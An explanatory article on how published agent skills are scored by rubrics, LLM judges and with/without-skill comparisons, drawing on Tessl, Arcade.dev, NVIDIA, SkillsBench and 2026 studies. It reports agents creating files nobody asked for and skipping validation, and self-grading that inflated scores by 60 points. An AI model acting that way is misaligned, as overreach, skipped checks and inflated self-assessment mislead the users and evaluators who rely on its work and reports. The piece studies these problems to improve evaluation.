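# When benchmarks for AI agent skills reward matching the rubric instead of being useful

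## What an agent skill is and how skills are scored

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent can load for a certain kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form. The agent is a language model running inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, files and skills and lets it work through many steps. Companies and individual programmers have published tens of thousands of skills since late 2025, far more than any user could try, so registries and benchmarks have begun to score and rank them. Many of the scores come from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a judge, a language model that decides whether the work meets each criterion. A skill can rise in such a ranking by meeting the criteria without becoming more useful to the people who install it.

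Two skills in the registry of Tessl, a company that hosts skills and makes tools for evaluating them, illustrate the problem. In spring 2026 Tessl rated its own tessl-skill-review-ci, which sets up automatic skill reviews in a software project, at 90% for quality, meaning how well the skill follows best practice. It rated skill-quality-auditor, which is built around Pantheon AI's *Skill-Judge Evaluation Framework*, at 89%. Tessl also had an agent attempt a handful of tasks for each skill, once with the skill and once without. With skill-quality-auditor the agent averaged 99%, which was 1.26 times its score without the skill, implying a baseline of about 79%. With tessl-skill-review-ci it averaged 50%, which was 0.67 times its score without the skill, implying a baseline of about 75%.

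The comparison is indirect because the two skills faced different tasks, five for one and six for the other, and a judge with a rubric scored these runs too. Tessl's overall score puts the Pantheon skill well ahead, 93 to 70. But a user who went by the quality score alone would have picked the skill that made the agent worse at Tessl's own tasks, because it scored one point higher.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

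Skills in this form date from 16 October 2025, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*. Anthropic released the format as an open standard on 18 December, and Microsoft adopted it in GitHub and its code editor, VS Code, within weeks, according to O'Reilly.

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder in which the only required file is SKILL.md. That file starts with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, followed by instructions in any format. The folder can also include scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

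An agent loads skills in stages. At startup, the harness shows the model only the name and description of every installed skill, which together take about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a task seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's entire SKILL.md file (the standard's recommended limit is 5,000 tokens). It opens the other files only when it needs them. For example, Anthropic's PDF skill keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file and includes a Python script that extracts a document's form fields. The agent can run the script without reading either the script or the PDF into its context, and the script works the same way every time.

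*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill more formally as S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition that determines whether the skill applies to the agent's situation and goal, π is the policy that turns observations and past steps into the next action, T determines when the skill has finished, and R is the interface through which an agent or program calls it. A tool is a single call with no decisions inside it, and a prompt template has no condition for starting or stopping. In a SKILL.md folder, the description mostly serves as C and the body mostly serves as π, so a skill can fail separately in its description or its body.

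Failure at C is common. Shaposhnikov (2026), in *A Proposed Framework For Evaluating Skills*, a study for Tessl, installed the relevant skill for 2,286 coding tasks and let Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, decide whether to use it. Claude Code used the skill in 41% of the tasks, so even excellent instructions could not help in the rest. When the prompt ordered it to use the skill, it did so in 98%.

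Skills also differ in purpose. In *Improving skill-creator*, Anthropic separates "capability uplift" skills, which help a model do something it cannot do reliably alone, from "encoded preference" skills, which make it do familiar work in a particular team's way, such as reviewing a non-disclosure agreement against set criteria. Better models may make capability uplift skills unnecessary. An encoded preference skill is only as useful as it is faithful to how the team actually works, and checking whether the agent followed its instructions is close to checking what its users care about.

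### Four ways to score a skill

The scoring method that uses the fewest resources is to have a judge read the skill's text. No agent uses the skill, so the judge assesses only the writing. Tessl offers a review of this kind that takes under a minute, but warns in *Check a skill's quality using review* that it does not show whether the skill improves an agent's output.

A judge can instead score an agent's output on a task against each criterion in a rubric. This is closer to what users care about, but the scores depend a good deal on who does the grading. In *Evaluating agent skills*, BuidlGuidl, a group of Ethereum developers, describes running 92 comparisons of agents with and without its skills and finding that self-grading had inflated its scores by 60 points.

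A test replaces the judge with a program that opens the finished file, or runs the finished code, and checks it against fixed rules. SkillsBench, an academic benchmark separate from the commercial index SkillBench described below, scores agents this way. It has 86 hand-built tasks in 11 professional fields, according to *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The evaluation company Vals AI keeps a public leaderboard, *SkillsBench*, for models attempting the same tasks with and without skills. Tests are consistent, but they cover only what someone can state as a fixed rule. Most of the benchmarks in Ding and colleagues' survey report only a pass or fail.

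The remaining method is to have a judge grade the steps the agent took. *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals*, an OpenAI guide (Kundel and Chua, 2026), mentions faults that checking only the final answer may miss, such as a skill that never triggers or an agent that skips a required step. Fixed rules can also check some steps, such as whether the agent opened the skill's file before it began. But an agent can lose marks for reaching the user's goal by an unexpected, possibly better, route.

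### From criteria to a number

Most rubrics turn into a score by weighted-sum scoring. Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i, and let mᵢ be 1 if the judge decides that the work meets it and 0 if not. For n criteria,

score = 100 × (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Some schemes also let mᵢ take values between 0 and 1, for partial success.

Tessl's *Prove a skill works using evaluation* gives a small example in which an agent has to write a commit message, the note a programmer attaches to a code change, in the Conventional Commits format. The agent writes the message first without the skill and then with it, and a judge scores each version on the same four criteria.

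| Criterion | Weight | Points without the skill | Points with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Commits format | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Valid type | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Subject line of 72 characters or fewer | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Blank line as separator | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The 50 in the third column is the no-skill baseline, the same agent's score on the same task without the skill. Skill lift is the score with the skill minus that baseline, here 50 points. Tessl's registry shows the ratio instead, which would be 2.0x here. Because a skill that raised an agent's score from 5 points to 10 would also have a ratio of 2.0x, the difference is the safer figure.

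All four criteria concern form, so a message that met them all but described the wrong change would score 100. Because the points are added together, a trivial success can also cancel a serious failure. In one of its rubrics for tessl-skill-review-ci, Tessl gives 9 points out of 100 for leaving the workflow file in valid YAML, which it needs to run, and another 9 for keeping a hidden marker in a comment. If the judge scored the other criteria by reading the text of a broken file, that file could still score 91.

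Users want to know how useful a skill is, meaning how much it improves the results they care about, on tasks its author did not tune it on, net of cost. Tasks used for tuning don't count because an author who has seen them can write the answers into the skill. A skill can also raise or lower cost. NVIDIA, the chip maker, describes single runs in which one skill cut an agent's token use from 617,306 to 142,540 and another, for installing software, more than doubled it, from 25,227 to 55,582. Skill lift measures usefulness only to the extent that the score tracks results people want and the tasks resemble theirs.

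### What three live schemes measure

Tessl's registry shows two main figures for a skill. One is for quality and comes from a review of the skill's text. A judge's marks for the description and for the content each count for 40% of this figure, and automatic format checks count for the other 20%. The judge marks the description for specificity, completeness, trigger terms and distinctiveness, and the content for conciseness, actionability, workflow clarity and sensible division into files. These eight criteria are reasonable, but none of them covers whether the instructions are correct. The review does catch empty skills. One called *agent-evaluation* got 100% for its description but 22% for its content, because it had placeholder comments where the solutions belonged, and its overall score was 60%.

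The registry's other figure, impact, compares an agent's results with and without the skill. This brings it closer to measuring usefulness, though less so than its name suggests. Tessl generates most of the tasks and rubrics from the skill itself, aiming to cover every instruction line by line, according to *GENERATE-EVAL-SCENARIOS (Skill-Based)*. Shaposhnikov's study also took its criteria from the skill's instructions and scored whether the agent followed them, not whether it succeeded at the task overall. On that measure, skills raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about 20 points across roughly 500 skills. Shaposhnikov had first discarded tasks that gave away their own criteria, which is good practice, but also tasks that any competent agent would handle the same way without the skill. On the latter, skills made no difference to the score. The 20-point gain therefore applies to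 tasks chosen because the skill should matter there, and it measures compliance, so an agent that faithfully follows bad instructions still scores well.

Arcade.dev, which makes software for connecting agents to tools, runs SkillBench, an index that had graded 39,014 skills from A to F by August 2026. *How SkillBench scores a skill* lists six dimensions, all of which describe the skill package rather than anything an agent did with it. Safety carries 35% of the weight, and "tool boundary", which is whether the skill declares and limits what it can touch, carries 25%. Quality of workflow gets 12%, provenance and portability 10% each, and discoverability 8%. A skill that breaks a hard rule, such as the one against embedded passwords, gets an F regardless of its other scores.

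These weights suit a company worried about what its staff install, but they are a poor guide to whether a skill helps. A skill with full marks on five dimensions and zero for workflow would score 88, and Arcade.dev gives an A for 85 or above. Any skill that runs code or writes files also loses safety marks, even if it does so for good reasons, and many skills are useful because they do those things. Arcade.dev reports that 62% of the 600 most popular skills earned a C or worse, slightly more than in the index as a whole, and concludes that popularity does not predict quality. The figure is equally consistent with the grades leaving out much of what users are looking for. Popularity is a weak measure of usefulness, so the figure does not show which explanation is right.

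NVIDIA comes closest to measuring a skill's effect. Its SkillEvaluator has an agent attempt each task with and without the skill, in two harnesses (Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex), and scores every run on five dimensions. The averages below are from 12 August 2026 and cover more than 300 skills for NVIDIA products, most of them tested with a single attempt per task. The second column follows NVIDIA's *Tier 3* documentation, which is somewhat newer than the scores.

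| Dimension | What decides the score | Without the skill | With the skill | Skill lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A judge, on up to five criteria | 46 | 87 | +41 |
| Discoverability | Fixed checks of the agent's steps | 42 | 82 | +40 |
| Effectiveness | Two judges: goal reached, expected behaviour shown | 39 | 78 | +39 |
| Efficiency | Fixed checks of the agent's steps | 43 | 78 | +35 |
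| Security | Fixed checks of the agent's steps | 97 | 98 | +1 |

Not all of this lift reflects help to the user. An agent without the skill cannot find or open it, so it automatically loses points for Discoverability and Efficiency. NVIDIA acknowledges this and advises readers to treat those two scores as signs that agents use the skill properly once they have it. It says it measures Correctness and Effectiveness the same way with and without the skill. But one of the five Correctness criteria is whether the agent identified the right skill, and if runs without the skill automatically fail it, that alone could account for up to 20 of the 41 points. Half of Effectiveness depends on whether the agent behaved as the task's author expected. NVIDIA also says it has published no comparison of these judges with human graders. The lifts are large enough that some real benefit seems likely, but it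 is hard to say how much.

*Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* points out that a safe, well-documented skill may not help an agent. Yet NVIDIA gives a skill a PASS when every dimension reaches the required level for at least one agent, regardless of the skill's measured lift. A skill could therefore pass with no lift if agents already did its tasks well.

### Why a score can come apart from usefulness

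People use rubric scores as a stand-in for usefulness because usefulness is slow and difficult to observe. The scores may work tolerably well for skills that nobody has adjusted to fit the rubric, since an author who takes the trouble to write clear steps has probably also tried to get them right. But once the score decides which skills people install, authors have a reason to work on the score directly, and the easiest way to meet a criterion often skips the care that made it a good sign of usefulness. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

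Rubric optimisation means changing a skill, prompt or model to raise its rubric score. It need not be dishonest, and much of it is already automatic. One Tessl command reviews a skill, rewrites it and reviews it again, up to three times by default, stopping early if the score reaches 90. It keeps the highest-scoring version without ever having an agent try the skill on a task. The Pantheon AI framework, which scores skills out of 140, gives a bonus point if the last main section is headed "References" and contains a three-column table. Such a table might help an agent choose which file to open, but an author can also add one in a minute to a skill that gives bad advice.

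There are four main views on how much weight such scores deserve. Defenders of rubrics say that they measure what users want. Their best case is encoded-preference skills, where the user has asked for a procedure and the rubric records whether the agent followed it. Others say that only results count, so a skill is useful if agents finish more tasks correctly with it than without it, and marks for anything else are at best a hint. A third view is that rankings separated by small margins are mostly noise, whatever the score measures. NVIDIA's reading guide, *Reports & Results*, treats any lift between −10 and +5 points as neutral, and by that standard 90% against 89% would not show a meaningful difference. The fourth view is that present rubrics can mislead because of how people make them, but that rubrics are sound if their criteria follow from real results and their judges' decisions agree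 with those of competent people.

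## The case for scoring skills by rubric

Strong models now finish many skill benchmark tasks with or without the skill. Defenders of rubrics conclude that a skill's value lies mainly in how the agent does the work: which library it picks, whether it runs the checks, whether its files follow the team's conventions. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) argues that the question is now whether an agent solves a task "the way I want it to", rather than whether it can solve it. The skills that Anthropic calls encoded preferences exist almost entirely to make an agent follow a team's own way of working.

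Kundel and Chua divide a skill author's goals into outcome, process, style and efficiency. A test of the finished work usually covers only outcome, while a rubric can cover all four. A rubric's separate criteria also show the author which behaviour the skill changed. Authors can write rubrics for skills that have no test suite, or for work such as design, where fixed rules can judge very little.

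### What a pass can hide

In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 49 software tasks, once with a matching skill and once without. With the skill, the share of tests passed rose by an average of 0.3 percentage points, and it did not change on 45 of the 49 tasks. Much of this is a ceiling effect, since the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests on 37 tasks without the skill.

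The agent's behaviour changed much more. Zhou and colleagues compared the two records of each task step by step and counted 522 instances of five patterns that they attribute to the skill. Some were helpful, such as an extra check for an edge case that the skill lists, but they class more than half as destructive. In those, the agent copied details such as a version number from the skill's template into a project where they did not fit, or created files that nobody had asked for. On one financial modelling task, the agent with the skill used 6.8 times as many tokens and had the same pass rate.

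This is good evidence that pass rates leave a lot out, but weaker evidence that a rubric would capture what they miss. Zhou and colleagues found the patterns with fixed rules that they did not check against human labels, and because they ran each condition only once, some of the differences may be due to chance. The worst failure in the study showed up only in the test results, and none of the five patterns covered it. On that task, the agent stopped after the skill's "commit and document" step, skipped the validation it would normally have done, and passed 80% of the tests instead of 100%.

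Defenders also worry about lucky successes, in which an agent opens the wrong skill or skips a required check and then passes by trial and error. Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, built rubrics to tell such runs from sound ones. They grade the agent's steps on four dimensions and keep the test result separate:

- Selection measures whether the agent opened the right skills and no others. If G is the set of right skills and S the set it opened, the score is 2 × |S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|). An agent that opens the one right skill and one wrong one gets 2/3.
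- Following is the weighted share of the skill's key steps that the agent completed. A step counts only if the record contains visible evidence of it, so an agent gets nothing for claiming to have done it.
- Composition measures whether the agent did dependent steps in the right order and passed the right files or results between them.
- Reflection measures whether it made the expected checks before submitting.

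A model drafts each rubric from the right skills and other task materials, then revises it after seeing real runs. SkillCoach keeps a revision only if it does better on held-out runs. The revised rubrics covered 84% of the key points in a reference that human annotators had prepared, up from 72% for the first drafts.

Zhu and colleagues then put five distractors, skills that did not apply to the task, alongside the right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell only from 72% to 70%, but its selection score fell from 98 to 78. The pass rate alone would not have shown that the model was much worse at finding the right skill with distractors present. This weakness could matter more in a larger library.

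Their training experiment is stronger support because its final measure was the test, not the rubric. They further trained (fine-tuned) two small Qwen models on records of successful runs. In one condition, the runs only had to pass the test. In the others, the runs also had to score at least 0.95 on the rubric. The table gives pass rates on kinds of task that the models had not trained on, with distractors present.

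| Runs used for training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 14% |
| Passed the test | 6% | 18% |
| Passed the test and the first-draft rubric | 16% | 28% |
| Passed the test and the revised rubric | 24% | 32% |

When Zhu and colleagues dropped the criteria for following key steps from the filter, the pass rates fell to 10% and 16%. So the scores for following key steps held information about later success that a pass alone did not. However, the pass rates are all multiples of two percentage points, which fits 50 test runs per model. If so, the fall from 8% to 6% is only one run. Zhu and colleagues had also selected tasks that agents mostly failed without the skill and mostly passed with it, so following the skill was almost bound to help.

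### Two rubrics for 500 skills

The Tessl study by Shaposhnikov and colleagues, published in June 2026, applies the defenders' reasoning to ordinary published skills. It develops the framework Shaposhnikov described in April. The researchers collected about 500 openly licensed skills from well-known organisations such as Google and Shopify. They dropped any that failed a security scan or needed something hard to reproduce, such as a live database. Agents wrote up to three tasks per skill, about 1,000 in all, and discarded tasks whose wording gave away the criteria.

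Each task came with two 100-point rubrics, which the agent did not see. The goal-completion rubric covered whether the agent produced what the user requested and whether the result was correct. The instruction-following rubric covered the preferences in the skill, such as library choices, naming rules, prohibited patterns and required steps.

Nineteen combinations of model and harness attempted the tasks with and without the skill, in about 38,000 runs. In the runs with a skill, the researchers told the agent that a relevant skill was available. This isolates the effect of the skill's instructions but leaves out the common failure in which an agent never opens the skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every run, so the scores do not show how closely another judge would have agreed. The judge also received the agent's logs, which would usually reveal whether the agent was using a skill.

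Every combination scored higher overall with the skill, by between 5.5 and 22.1 points. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score:

| Opus 4.8 | Without the skill | With the skill | Skill lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 59.8 | 88.0 | +28.2 |
| Goal completion | 93.3 | 97.5 | +4.2 |
| Overall | 76.6 | 92.7 | +16.2 |

The overall figures fit a simple average of the two rubrics. Instruction following therefore contributed 14.1 points of the lift (half of 28.2) and goal completion 2.1, so 87% of the lift came from criteria written from the skill's own text. The same calculation gives between 78% and 87% for 17 of the 19 combinations. The exceptions are NVIDIA's two small Nemotron models. The larger one completed no more of its goals with the skill than without, so its entire lift came from instruction following.

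The size of the headline lift thus depends heavily on how the two scores are weighted. If goal completion counted for 80% of the overall score instead of half, Opus 4.8's lift would be 9.0 points. Shaposhnikov and colleagues say the more important score depends on the use, and they report both so readers can choose their own weights.

The skills raised Opus 4.8's goal completion by only 4.2 points, but it had only 6.7 points left to gain, so the small lift doesn't show that the skills were of little help. Shaposhnikov and colleagues suspect that their generated tasks were too easy to separate strong models on this measure, and that hard tasks may be difficult to generate fully automatically. Harder tasks might or might not show a larger benefit.

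Cost is a better practical argument. With skills, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 scored 91.1 overall at $0.89 per task, against 92.7 at $3.26 for Opus 4.8. The researchers conclude that a cheaper model with a skill can often replace an expensive one. Both scores include the instruction-following rubric, but the conclusion also holds for goal completion alone, where Claude Haiku 4.5 with skills scored 93.0 at $0.11 per task and Opus 4.8 without skills scored 93.3 at $2.66. That is a large saving for someone who knows in advance which skill a job needs.

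### What a rubric drawn from the skill measures

The main objection to the instruction-following rubric is that it is circular. Tessl's instructions for generating tasks recommend tasks that an agent could reasonably solve in several ways, only some of which follow the skill. For example, if the skill requires a particular library, the task leaves the choice open and the criteria name the library. An agent without the skill can then meet the criterion only if it happens to choose that library. Tessl's *Introducing Task Evals* accordingly describes the baseline as how well the agent "already does what the skill asks".

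The arithmetic makes the problem plain. Let wᵢ be the points for criterion i, pᵢ the chance that the agent meets it without the skill, and qᵢ the chance that it meets it with the skill. Then

expected lift = w₁(q₁ − p₁) + w₂(q₂ − p₂) + … + wₙ(qₙ − pₙ)

This sum does not depend on whether the instruction is good advice. The lift is largest where pᵢ is low, meaning the agent would rarely take the instructed action unprompted. This is true of specialist knowledge, but also of arbitrary conventions and mistakes. A skill that required an obsolete library could produce a large lift, because a competent agent would rarely choose that library on its own.

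Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the runs with a skill, so they call the improvement "expected by construction". They argue that the result still shows that skills contain choices that differ from a model's defaults and change what the model does. They add that an agent that reaches the goal but ignores instructions may leave code that is less safe or harder to maintain.

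Their reply works well for comparisons between models. Every model was scored on the same criteria, yet GLM 5.1 gained 20.3 points overall and Kimi K2.6 only 7.1, and circularity cannot explain that difference. The reply is weaker for comparisons between skills, which a registry makes when it ranks skills by their gains in rubric score. Each skill has its own rubric, drawn from its own text, so a higher score for one skill than another may mean only that the first was easier for agents to follow or differed more from what they would have done anyway.

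The breakdown by subject shows a similar pattern. Instruction-following scores rose most for media and file processing (38.1 points) and least for testing and code quality (16.7). Shaposhnikov and colleagues explain that the media and file skills contain exact procedures, while the testing and code skills contain mostly general principles, and they suggest that knowledge which fits into a workflow makes a good skill. They may be right, but a judge can also check an exact command more easily than a principle, so skills full of principles could be just as useful and show smaller gains because they are harder to mark.

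Circularity matters much less to an author who is improving a skill, because that author wants to know whether agents follow the text. Tessl (2026) describes a skill for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. Three Claude models completely failed three of its criteria, even with the skill loaded. Since a stronger model made no difference, Tessl concluded that the skill did not explain those points clearly enough. A criterion that agents meet equally well without the skill marks text that the author can probably delete. *Skill evaluators*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a similar check, in which a judge rates on a five-step scale how fully an agent followed a skill.

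#### One skill, two kinds of criterion

One of the skills in the Tessl study, hf-cli, covers the command-line tool of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The tool's command changed from `huggingface-cli` to `hf`, and the task was to repair a script that no longer worked because it used the old command. The agent used the new command when it had the skill, but kept the old one for every operation when it didn't.

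Here, following the skill is useful in itself, because a script that calls a command that no longer works does not do its job. But the points for using `hf` count toward the instruction-following rubric, so some of what looks like mere obedience in the Opus 4.8 row is real help. Splitting the lift into 87% and 13% therefore understates what the skills did for users, though the published averages do not show by how much.

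Other criteria in the same rubric are closer to house style. One gives 10 points if the string `huggingface-cli` appears nowhere in the file, so mentioning it in a harmless comment about where the script came from would lose them. Another gives 10 points for checking the user's identity with exactly `hf auth whoami`, so a different method that worked would presumably get nothing. The rubric also counts one piece of knowledge several times. The researchers list four criteria, worth 30 points in total, on which the two solutions differed, and all four depend on knowing the new commands.

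Whether a criterion measures usefulness or conformity can depend on what the user asked for. One authentication criterion gives 10 points for relying on an environment variable instead of a login command. In another task that might be a matter of taste, but here the user had asked for it.

#### Whether following the skill helps finish the task

In *Skill-Use*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) took the circular part of the design further by keeping only rubric requirements that a strong model would not meet without the skill. To check this design against results, they recorded separately whether the agent completed the task. They then paired each of 779 runs in which an agent in Claude Code had opened the right skill with a run by the same model on the same task without skills.

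The score for following the skill runs from 0 to 1, with 70% of the weight on doing what the skill prescribes and 30% on avoiding what it forbids. Agents that scored above about 0.5 completed more of the task than they did without the skill, while those that scored lower completed less. Han and colleagues think a half-followed procedure is worse than none because the agent commits to a format or set of tools and then fails to follow through. They also report that skills help when they give steps to carry out rather than rules about style.

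This gives defenders of rubric scoring some of the evidence they need, since the rubric did not create the link between following the skill and getting results. But the pairing controls only for the task and the model. A run that goes wrong early, for any reason, will probably score badly both for following the skill and for completing the task, so the skill may not account for all of the link.

### How well rubric scores agree with tests

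Shaposhnikov and colleagues also appeal to work by Scale AI, a company that produces training data and evaluations. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. For each problem, an agent explored the code and wrote a rubric without seeing those tests. A judge then scored 16 candidate fixes written by a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, without running them.

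The scores agreed well with the tests. Their ROC-AUC was 0.886, meaning that a randomly chosen fix that passed would outscore a randomly chosen fix that failed about 89% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring fix solved 40.6% of the problems, compared with 22.6% for a random pick and 51.4% for a perfect one. Picking with tests that the same agent wrote for this purpose solved 33.6%, and those tests cost $0.52 per problem, compared with $0.29 for the rubrics. This comparison matters for skills without a test suite, where the realistic alternative to a rubric is often a set of tests that an AI has just written.

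Raghavendra and colleagues took fixes that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, and had GPT-5 sort the criteria those fixes had failed. It classed 54% of the failures as useful, mostly because the fix had missed the root cause or an edge case, and 46% as unhelpful, for example because the criterion demanded one particular solution. GPT-5 had also done the original grading, so the 54% may be too high. Fixes written by the projects' own programmers, all of which passed the tests, averaged only 82 out of 100 on the same kind of rubric.

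A rubric can catch errors that tests miss, but it can also penalize a correct fix. For example, saving a figure with a small inset chart in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, could crash the program. A candidate fix stopped the crash by treating the inset as a box of zero size, and it passed every test. But the saved figure no longer placed the inset correctly, and the rubric had criteria for the inset's position and size. The same rubric required the programmer to set a specific variable in a specific function, so a correct fix that worked differently could have lost those points.

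These results support Tessl's goal-completion rubric more than its instruction-following one. Raghavendra and colleagues' agent wrote its criteria from a description of the problem and from the code itself, so they mostly tested whether a fix would solve the problem. A rubric drawn from a skill inherits the skill's flaws. The fixes came from a model that had not been trained to score well on the rubric, and the researchers leave open what would happen with one that had.

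### Work that has no tests

Rubrics are hardest to replace where no fixed rule can settle whether the work is good. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had agents turn designs from Figma, a design program, into working web pages, and make teaching videos and presentations from source documents. Experts wrote a skill for each kind of work, which both guided the agent and defined the rubric for its steps. For example, "Extract the colours and fonts before building components" is both an instruction and something a judge can look for in the record of the agent's work.

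The experts' involvement made the marking more consistent. Three judge models scored the same 92 web-page runs with two sets of rubrics. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.46 with eight rubrics written by a language model and 0.60 with four written by experienced engineers. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the number of rubrics also changed, expertise may not account for the entire gain. Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong.

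Gupta and Chandwani had an expert compare pairs of finished pages without knowing which agent had made them. Over 135 comparisons, the expert preferred the work of Codex and Claude Code to that of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and the same two agents also scored higher on the rubrics. For individual runs, though, agreement between the expert and the judges was close to chance, at 0.06 for the rubric on the agent's steps and 0.08 for the one on the finished page. This suggests that such a rubric can identify a clearly weaker agent over many runs but is a poor guide to which of two pages a person would prefer.

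They also ran a small comparison of seven pairs of runs, one in each pair with the skill and one without. The skill raised the average rubric score by 0.33 on a five-point scale, but this gain can be criticized as circular for the same reason as Tessl's. Only two of the seven runs without the skill produced a page that could go online, a result that doesn't depend on the rubric.

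## The case for scoring skills by results

The opposing view is that a skill should be judged only by how much it improves the agent's finished work, however closely the agent followed it. On this view, the test should not depend on the skill's instructions. If those instructions call for a certain library, the test checks whether the program gives the right output, whichever library the agent used.

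### How a paired comparison works

A high pass rate with a skill shows little on its own, because the agent might have passed just as often without it. Benchmarks that score by results therefore run every task in pairs:

1. The benchmark's makers fix a task, a test, and a container, which is a sealed copy of the files and software the task needs.
2. An agent attempts the task in a fresh container without the skill.
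3. The same model in the same harness attempts it in another fresh container with the skill available.
4. The same test marks both results.
5. The makers repeat both runs, often three times, then average the results within each task and across tasks.

Let aₜ be the share of runs that pass task t without the skill, and bₜ the share that pass with it. For n tasks,

skill lift = 100 × [(b₁ − a₁) + (b₂ − a₂) + … + (bₙ − aₙ)] / n

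Lift compares results on the same task with and without the skill, so a hard task lowers both scores and doesn't count against the skill. A skill that changes nothing has an expected lift of zero, and a harmful one has a negative lift.

*Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses the paired design to score a single skill. Its tool, SkillTester, scores each task from 0 to 100 and averages the scores.

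| Outcome of the two runs | Points |
|---|---|
| The agent did not invoke the skill | 0 |
| The run with the skill failed | 0 |
| Only the run with the skill succeeded | 100 |
| Both succeeded, and the skill saved tokens or time | 50 to 100 |
| Both succeeded at equal cost | 50 |
| Both succeeded, but the skill added cost | 20 to 50 |

When both runs succeed, SkillTester divides the tokens used with the skill by the tokens used without it, and does the same for time. Each ratio r gives an efficiency score of 50 − 25 × log₂(r), kept between 0 and 100, and e is the average of the two scores. The task's score is e if e is at least 50, and 20 + 0.6e otherwise. A skill that halves both tokens and time therefore gets 75, and one that doubles both gets 35.

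The first rule is sensible, because a skill that the agent never opened should get no credit for the agent's success. But the points can rank skills in the wrong order. A skill that doubles the cost of ten tasks the agent could already do scores 35. A skill that lets the agent complete three out of ten tasks it would otherwise fail, with the other seven failing either way, scores only 30. SkillTester also gives 0 both when a skill makes the agent fail a task it would have finished and when the agent fails with or without the skill, so the score can't show harm.

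It also runs each task only once per condition. If an agent passes half the time with or without the skill, then on about a quarter of tasks it will fail without the skill and pass with it, and the skill will get 100 points by luck. Plain skill lift doesn't have this bias, because chance gains and chance losses cancel out on average.

### What SkillsBench found

The main evidence for results-based scoring comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the academic benchmark whose tasks Vals AI uses for its leaderboard. It compares three conditions: no skill, curated skills that people wrote, and skills that the agent writes for itself before starting. People wrote the task instructions, which never name a skill, and fixed programs decide whether each run passes.

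The first version appeared in February 2026, with 7,308 runs. According to an announcement that onusoz (2026) reposted, the developers checked every task with several AI companies to remove errors before releasing version 1.1 in June. The table compares the first version's results with those in the current version of the paper.

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks evaluated | 84 | 87 |
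| Combinations of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Pass rate without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Pass rate with curated skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Average skill lift, in points | 16.2 | 16.6 |
| Smallest lift by field | 4.5 (software) | 9.7 (mathematics and operations research) |
| Largest lift by field | 51.9 (healthcare) | 28.8 (natural science) |
| Tasks made worse | 16 | 13 |
| Lift from self-written skills | −1.3 | −8.1 to −11.5 |

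The average lift persisted after the corrections and a change of models, which is good evidence that it wasn't caused by a few faulty tasks. The figures for individual fields are much less reliable. Maman points out in *Why I Wouldn't Act on SkillsBench* that healthcare's 51.9-point lift came from two tasks. The current version has no healthcare category, and software's lift went from 4.5 to 11.6 points. Jiang and colleagues add that fields may differ in how strict their tests are and how well people wrote their skills, so even a large sample would not show that one field inherently benefits more from skills.

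The gains are also uneven across tasks. On one task, which involves replaying stored model computations, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. The ten tasks with the largest gains improved by an average of 67 points and accounted for almost half of the benchmark's total net gain. The other 77 tasks gained about 10 points on average.

Skills that made performance worse usually prescribed a method that was correct but too demanding for the agent to carry out, or replaced a better one the agent would have chosen itself. The largest loss was 39.3 points in the first version and 7.4 points, averaged over 18 combinations, in the current version.

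Agents did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills in all three combinations that Li and colleagues tested. Some of these skills contained errors stated with confidence. In other runs, the agent never found the skill it had written, or writing it took effort away from the task, so the result doesn't measure only how well models write skills.

#### Who leads, and how repeatable the scores are

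As of 19 November 2026, Vals AI ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first with 69.8%, at $0.09 per task. Grok 4.5 had 66.0%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 61.6% at $4.52 per task. All three ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The ranking uses the score with skills, so a model can rank high because it does the tasks well without them. MiniMax-M3 had the largest lift from skills of the ten that Vals AI displays, 25.4 points, but ranked 20th. The score with skills is the relevant figure for choosing an agent, and the lift is the relevant one for deciding whether to write skills for an agent already in use.

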